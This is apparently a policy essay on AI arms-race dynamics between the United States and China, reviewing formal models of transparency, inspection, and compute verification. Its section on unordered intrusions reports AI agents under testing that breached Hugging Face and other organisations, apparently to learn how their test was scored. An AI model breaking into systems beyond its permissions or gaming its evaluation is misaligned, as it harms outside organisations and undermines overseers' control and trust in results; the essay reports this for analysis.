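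Showing an AI model carries a different risk. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), a reply to Green and Long, discusses the danger that technology will spread. This danger is serious for AI because of distillation, in which others train their own model on the outputs of the one shown. A company that publishes only scores gives away much less, but outsiders then have to trust that the scores are accurate.

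AI programmes have a much larger physical presence than hacking operations. Hackers can work from an ordinary office, while the most advanced models need data centres that a satellite can find. But a general AI model can help to design a weapon or plan a campaign without anyone first entering the rival's territory or computers. Stuxnet's makers, by contrast, had to explore Iran's networks before they could attack, which gave Iran some chance of noticing.

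Overall, AI power is easier to see than cyber power. If hidden strength alone were enough to make states fight, it would probably have done so in cyberspace, and mostly it hasn't. But restraint there seems to depend on the belief that a cyber attack does limited harm. A government that thought its rival was months away from an AI that could overpower everyone else would not expect the harm to be limited. The cyber record is therefore good evidence about ordinary competition in AI, but weak evidence about a race that both sides believe will be decisive.

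### Intrusions that no government ordered

In 2026 AI companies discovered that their own agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with software tools, had entered other organisations' systems without permission. From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently to work out how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI agents had also probed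 US government websites over the summer.

Suppose something similar had happened to a Chinese ministry during a confrontation over Taiwan. Investigators might trace the intrusion to servers used by an American company that also supplies the American government. Hundreds of intruders sharing information would look like an organised operation. Beijing could ask Washington for an explanation, but OpenAI itself could not have given one for nine days after the July attack began, and the entire Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days.

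Governments have misjudged who was behind a cyber intrusion before. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, intruders got into American military networks, and senior officials feared that they were Saddam Hussein's hackers. They were three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* describes a related danger, in which malicious software spreads by accident into systems connected with nuclear weapons. An AI agent could also end up in such systems by accident, because it can go somewhere that neither its developer nor any government chose.

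Nina Kollars, another of Buchanan's reviewers, argues that states in cyberspace often can't tell how closely an intruder is connected to a government, in addition to being unsure of a rival's intentions and the power of its weapons. She thinks this may make them more cautious about retaliating, since they might punish the wrong people. Accidents by AI agents could encourage the same caution. They also give governments a new excuse, because a state that had ordered an attack could blame a runaway agent. A rival that expected such lies might not believe a true account of an accident.

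Unlike human spies, agents often leave written records of their reasoning, which could help reveal their intent. METR used such records to judge what the agents in July were trying to do. A foreign government, however, would have to trust that the company had handed over complete and genuine records, and that the written reasoning matched what the agents were doing.

In 2020 Buchanan and Cunningham found that the United States and China had a general defence hotline and another for cyber crime, but none for a cyber crisis. In September 2026, Axios reported that the two governments had agreed on a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel would have helped little in mid-July, when OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own.

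## Would knowing more about a rival's AI make competition safer?

Most people who worry about AI's opacity want governments to know more about each other's AI. Several researchers have tested that idea with formal models, simplified games in which each player chooses whatever serves them best. Their answers differ, largely because they study different kinds of knowledge. A government may learn how strong its rival is or what the rival is doing, such as whether it has stopped building more dangerous systems.

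### Knowing how strong the rival is

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known warning that knowing more about rivals can make competition more dangerous. It models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, m, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures how much the teams dislike each other's success.

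With two teams, the choices that neither would want to change alone depend on what the teams know:

- If neither team knows anyone's capability, not even its own, both choose s = m/(2e), or 1 if that is larger than 1.
- If each team knows only its own capability, c, it chooses s = c/(1 + e), again up to 1.
- If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses s = d/e, where d is the size of its lead, again up to 1.

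The last rule comes from the trailing team's temptation to overtake. If the leader's safety level is s, the trailing team can win by choosing a level just below s − d, and winning that way is worth about s − d to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking is the better choice whenever s is greater than d/e, so the leader can't raise its safety level above d/e without giving the other team a reason to overtake.

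| What the two teams know | Chance of disaster, m = 2 and e = 1 | Chance of disaster, m = 1 and e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% |
| Both teams' | 42% | 42% |

Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. That holds in the first column, but in the second, teams that know their own capability become safer when they also learn their rival's. Real AI companies know at least roughly how good their models are, so the safest row, where teams don't know even their own capability, doesn't apply to them. The relevant comparison is between the other two rows.

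Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager study the same choice between safety and speed in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, with states as the players. They find that information about a rival can lower or raise the risk. A state that learns it is far behind may stop racing recklessly, while states that learn they are nearly level may neglect safety more. The rule for public capabilities shows both effects. With e = 1, the risk of disaster is 80 percent when the leader is 0.2 ahead and zero when it is 1 ahead.

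It is hard to say which effect applies to the United States and China. Most tests put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind. That gap is small if a Chinese company could close it by taking more risks and large if it couldn't, but no benchmark measures this. The theoretical model also lets each team choose its safety level only once, so no team can observe a rival and respond.

### When doubt replaces weapons

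In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström consider a big power facing a small one that may have weapons of mass destruction. The small power decides whether to acquire the weapons and whether to admit inspectors. The big power decides whether to attack, without knowing for certain what the small power has. Baliga and Sjöström find that keeping inspectors out can reduce the small power's need to arm, because the big power has to allow for the possibility that it already has.

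Suppose a big power gains 1 by attacking an unarmed country and loses 4 by attacking an armed one. It will attack only if it thinks the chance that the country is armed is below one in five. If it puts the chance at one in four, even an unarmed country is safe. If inspectors could prove that the country was unarmed, the country would have to buy weapons or risk an attack. But uncertainty also leads the big power to make mistakes, sometimes attacking a harmless country and sometimes leaving a dangerous one alone.

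After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an American interrogator that he had not wanted to show Iran how weak Iraq was. Doubt about Iraq's weapons also helped bring about the American invasion in 2003, so ambiguity that deters one enemy can provoke another.

This result assumes that weapons deter an attack. But a state that expects its rival's AI to become overwhelming soon has a reason to act before it does, which is the reasoning behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In that case, a weak state puts itself in danger by seeming strong. Doubt about a country's AI can also lead its rival to build more, so the country saves the cost of an arsenal but its rival spends more on its own.

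### Knowing whether the rival has stopped

The latest of these models, in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), concerns what rivals can see of each other's conduct. Two firms are developing a dangerous technology, though the players could also be states. Each firm advances at the same speed until it stops for good. Its profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. The risk of a disaster that ruins both depends only on how far the leader has gone, and ends when both have stopped.

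If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race goes no further than the point where the technology is so dangerous that a firm left racing alone would rather stop. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too, so neither has a reason to continue. Competition can still take them past the point where a monopolist would have stopped.

The researchers then suppose that news that a firm has stopped reaches its rival after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped falls behind and remains exposed to any disaster its rival causes. In their main example, progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time, a rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25, and firms discount the future at a rate of 0.1. Disaster strikes at a rate of 1, so a race lasts one unit of time on average. If both firms race forever, each firm's expected discounted profits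 total about 1.18 times its current rate of profit.

| Average time before the rival learns of a stop | Value of stopping first |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 1 unit | 4.7 |
| 5 units | 1.9 |
| 15 units | 1.18 |
| 30 units | 0.96 |
| The rival never learns | 0.74 |

Racing forever is therefore self-sustaining only if news takes more than 15 units on average to arrive. If news is slower than that, neither firm would stop first against a rival that will keep racing, though the two might still manage to stop together. If it is faster, a firm does better by stopping first.

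A limit of 15 units is very lenient when the average race ends in disaster after one. The race in this example is so deadly that even a small chance of a reply in time makes stopping worthwhile. With a disaster rate of 0.6, the limit falls to 7 units, because a firm has more to gain by racing on. The firms therefore need better information when the technology is less dangerous, provided they agree on how dangerous it is, which leading AI developers and governments don't.

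This assumes that each firm trusts the other to be rational. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival might never stop. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. If news that a rival has stopped takes more than 2.3 units on average to arrive, two rational firms can still agree to stop at the same moment. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, no such agreement holds and every race ends in disaster, because each firm would rather keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If the news is faster still, a firm can risk stopping first, and cooperation becomes possible again. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore make competition more dangerous, even though a larger one can make it safer.

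This model fits AI badly in two ways. First, firms in the model stop for good, but a company that pauses AI training can start again the next day. The researchers expect that if firms could restart, threats to resume might support an early stop but might also keep a race going past the model's original limit. Second, a pause in AI is hard to see. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage doubts that outside signals alone could show whether a data centre is doing authorised or unauthorised work. A satellite can show that the chips are running, but the model requires rivals to learn what work has stopped.

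### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspectors could supply that information, but arms control with inspections is rare. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman find this puzzling in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), because arming is expensive and rivals should usually be able to agree to keep the same balance of power at a lower cost. They argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying without revealing so much that it endangers the state. They trace the problem through the great powers' rivalry between the world wars, the Cold War, and Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had good reason to worry about inspections. In 1999 American officials acknowledged to reporters that they had used the United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

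Suppose a state that cheats on an agreement gains 3 if nobody notices and loses 6 if inspectors catch it. It will comply if the chance of being caught is at least one in three. Now suppose that inspections good enough to achieve this would reveal military secrets worth 5 to the state, while the agreement would save it 4. The state will refuse to sign, even though it would like an agreement and would keep to it. A deal becomes possible if inspectors can detect cheating just as reliably while seeing less, or if the agreement is worth more.

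Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think both conditions hold for superintelligence, though not for AI in general. They assume for the sake of argument, as advocates of an American race do, that the first state with superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage. But they argue that racing would risk war with China, loss of control over the AI, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. A state would therefore gain far more from an agreement than it usually does from arms control, and could accept losing some secrets in return.

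Katzke and Futerman also argue that a superintelligence project would be easier to inspect than general AI, which belongs in the dead zone for arms control. Such a project would need the largest data centres, and a state could limit what inspectors learn by keeping its military computers elsewhere. They acknowledge that inspection would become harder if better methods cut the computing power required, or if developers could spread training over many sites.

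The first possibility already looks serious, given how little compute Moonshot seems to have used to train Kimi K2.5. It is also unclear how an inspector would recognise a superintelligence project, because the companies that might build one also train general models for the public in the same kind of data centres.

Katzke and Futerman use Jervis's stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, to argue that verification needn't be perfect. They give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If q is the chance that the rival is holding back, restraint has an expected payoff of 10q and racing has one of 2q + (1 − q). A state should therefore hold back whenever q is above one in nine, which an inspection system could establish while leaving a good deal of doubt.

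That low figure comes from treating a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as only slightly worse than a race, on the ground that a race is likely to end in disaster anyway. But a government that believes superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage may fear being at its rival's mercy much more than it fears a race. If being the only one to hold back were worth −20 instead of 0, q would have to exceed 72 percent, so verification could still be imperfect but would have to be good.

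If a state gives up on agreement and tries to race in secret, good secrecy could be more dangerous than poor secrecy. Katzke and Futerman point out that if foreign spies can get into an American project, China can keep pace by stealing its results. If they cannot, China may conclude that it is losing and attack the project.

### A short race or a long one?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage draw opposite conclusions about how fast AI should develop. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, when governments know something transformative is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. The longer this period lasts, the more chances they have to misjudge each other. In 2025 she expected full AGI to be 15 to 30 years away, with less complete systems arriving sooner.

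Kreps also expects AGI to reduce misunderstanding. A government could use it to predict how a blockade or sanctions would affect a crisis and how the other side would probably interpret the move. Governments and companies would run their own systems but follow common rules for testing them, so that rivals with different aims might at least make similar forecasts. This part of her case is speculative. In a crisis, a government would have little reason to believe a forecast from its rival's AI, and it might trust its own AI too much, a danger Kreps mentions.

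In 2025, Brundage expected that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He thinks speed itself is the danger. Companies used to hold finished models back for months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers days or weeks. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did.

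One crisis he fears is a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to one another faster than people can understand what is happening. He also fears a preemptive war, because a government might believe it had only weeks to stop a rival. In the Cold War, the superpowers had years to develop their ideas about deterrence and set up hotlines.

If a long, uncertain period carries a 2 percent risk of a serious crisis each year, the risk over 20 years is about 33 percent. Compressing the same development into five years is safer only if the annual risk stays below about 7.8 percent. Kreps in effect assumes that developing AI four times as fast would raise the annual risk less than fourfold, while Brundage thinks that corner-cutting and shorter decision times would raise it by more than that.

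Kreps also assumes a moderate level of transparency, in which key governments and companies can see benchmark results, the size of training runs or similar signs. The collection's editors ask whether competition would make such openness less likely. In 2026, outsiders tested and ranked more models than ever, but American companies held back some of their most capable ones for months, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's analysis of how fast the company's research was going.

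Kreps's argument no longer supports a fast race if the race becomes secretive. Brundage's argument would hold even with perfect transparency, because companies that can see each other clearly may still rush. Kreps and Brundage agree that tracking computing power would help.

### Uncertainty that lasts

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that uncertainty can favour peace if it is deep and permanent. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he lists several things that no government can be sure of. Experts disagree about what current AI can do, new methods keep upsetting forecasts based on computing power, and AI that speeds up its own development makes the future even harder to predict. Governments also don't know what their rivals have discovered about them. Drexler's example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had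 been inside important American networks for years before the United States discovered it in 2023.

He concludes that no state can be confident of winning an AI race, so a strategy that depends on winning is a bad bet. He also thinks ending the uncertainty could be dangerous, because a nuclear power that became convinced it was losing might use extreme measures. He mentions a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, which could destroy unprotected electronics, including those in data centres, for hundreds of kilometres without directly killing anyone on the ground.

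The weakness of this argument is that a state with no hope of dominating may still race because it fears losing, and under the planning rule such a state builds more as its uncertainty grows. The uncertainty Drexler describes discourages a bid for supremacy but does little to discourage an expensive effort to keep up. It also works only on leaders who recognise how little they know, and leaders have often gone to war wrongly certain that they would win.

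*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which has not yet been peer-reviewed, reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. Two states, one ahead of the other, each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. If a state that races wins, there is a 15 percent chance of disaster. The researchers vary the gap between the states, the advantage of winning, the cost of a disaster, and how uncertain everyone is about whether superintelligence can be built and what it would take.

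When there is little uncertainty and the states don't fear a disaster enough, the leader races out of confidence and the laggard out of desperation. Moderate uncertainty makes a pause sensible in more conditions, because neither side can be sure that a sprint would succeed. The temptation to race is strongest when the two states are almost level.

Uncertainty about the technology could affect the incentive to race differently from uncertainty about the rival. Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes a race less attractive to both the United States and China, while doubt about whether China is close to it makes a race more attractive to the United States.

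Officials seem very unsure about both AI's abilities and its effects. For OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, interviewed senior people in American national security, and none of them felt able to predict how AI would change it. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, said that decision-makers were torn between claims that AI would end the human race and claims that it couldn't add four-digit numbers. Another interviewee thought officials had enough information but would believe in AI's abilities only after using it themselves. If so, better estimates of a rival's AI would change policy less than the formal models suggest, because the players in those models act on whatever they learn.

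### What governments have agreed

After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments expected to hold the next exchange by November. The American government said both sides had agreed on the name. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

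Talks between rivals are useful after an accident, when both sides want to avoid an unintended war, but much less useful for showing that a country has slowed down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, news that a rival has stopped is always true, whereas a diplomat can falsely claim that a project has stopped. Fearon's account of bargaining explains why a government might want to do this. Talks could still help if each side later checked the other's statements against information from other sources.

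Brundage suggests modest steps that would give each side more to check. Countries could notify each other before releasing a major new model, let foreign researchers visit laboratories under safeguards, and work together on ways to keep AI under control. Advance notice would restore some of the warning governments used to get from watching shipyards, but only about models the developer intended to release.

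### Could inspectors count computing power?

Verifying compute would be more ambitious. Most advanced AI chips come from a handful of factories, so an agreement could begin there. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a study for the British research agency ARIA, propose adding a small security processor to each AI chip. The processor would record what the chip did and could prove particular facts about the chip's activity, such as whether it followed an agreed rule on training. An international body would keep a register of chip factories, chips and large data centres.

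This approach addresses the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. A chip could show that its owner had kept to an agreement without revealing the model it was running, much as inspectors under New START could count warheads while they were covered.

Each government would have to believe that the other had not hidden a flaw in the processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two mutually suspicious groups of countries could each build a processor, and that the chip would lock itself if the two processors gave different results. Inspectors would also thoroughly test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, their chance of finding at least one bad device would depend on how many bad devices there were.

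| Compromised devices | Chance that inspectors test at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 1,700 (about what Kimi K2.5's training would have needed) | 82% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

These figures assume that a test always exposes the flaw. Even if it does, sampling works well against a government trying to train a large model in secret but badly against one trying to steal a finished model, because the theft might require only one compromised device. The proposal therefore relies on several other safeguards, including guards and cameras at the factories and help from national intelligence agencies.

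The millions of chips that already exist are a bigger obstacle. Pruet and colleagues estimate that more than five million are working on AI in the United States alone. None has a processor that both governments trust, so a treaty would have to register them or wait for them to wear out. Even a perfect register would not show how good a rival's methods were. No government has adopted such a system.

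### When does opacity make the dilemma worse?

The models disagree less than they seem to, because each one hides something different from the players.

| What a government cannot see | Opacity dulls the dilemma if | Opacity sharpens the dilemma if |
|---|---|---|
| How strong its rival is | The two are nearly level and would cut more corners if they knew it | One is far ahead, and the other would give up a reckless sprint if it knew |
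| Whether a weak rival is armed | Suspicion is enough to deter an attack, so the weak state need not arm | Suspicion invites sabotage or leads the other side to build more |
| Whether its rival has stopped | Trust is low, and slightly faster news would tempt each side to wait for the other | News is so slow that stopping first does not pay |
| Whether the technology would be decisive | Neither side can count on winning | Each side fears that its rival will win |

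A general increase in transparency could therefore help in some situations and do harm in others. If exact test scores were published, two rivals might learn that they are almost level without learning whether the other would keep a promise to slow down. Proof that a rival is keeping a particular promise is more reliably useful, because it lets a state hold back without having to guess. Such proof can also reveal much less than a full account of what the rival's AI can do, which makes it less dangerous to give.
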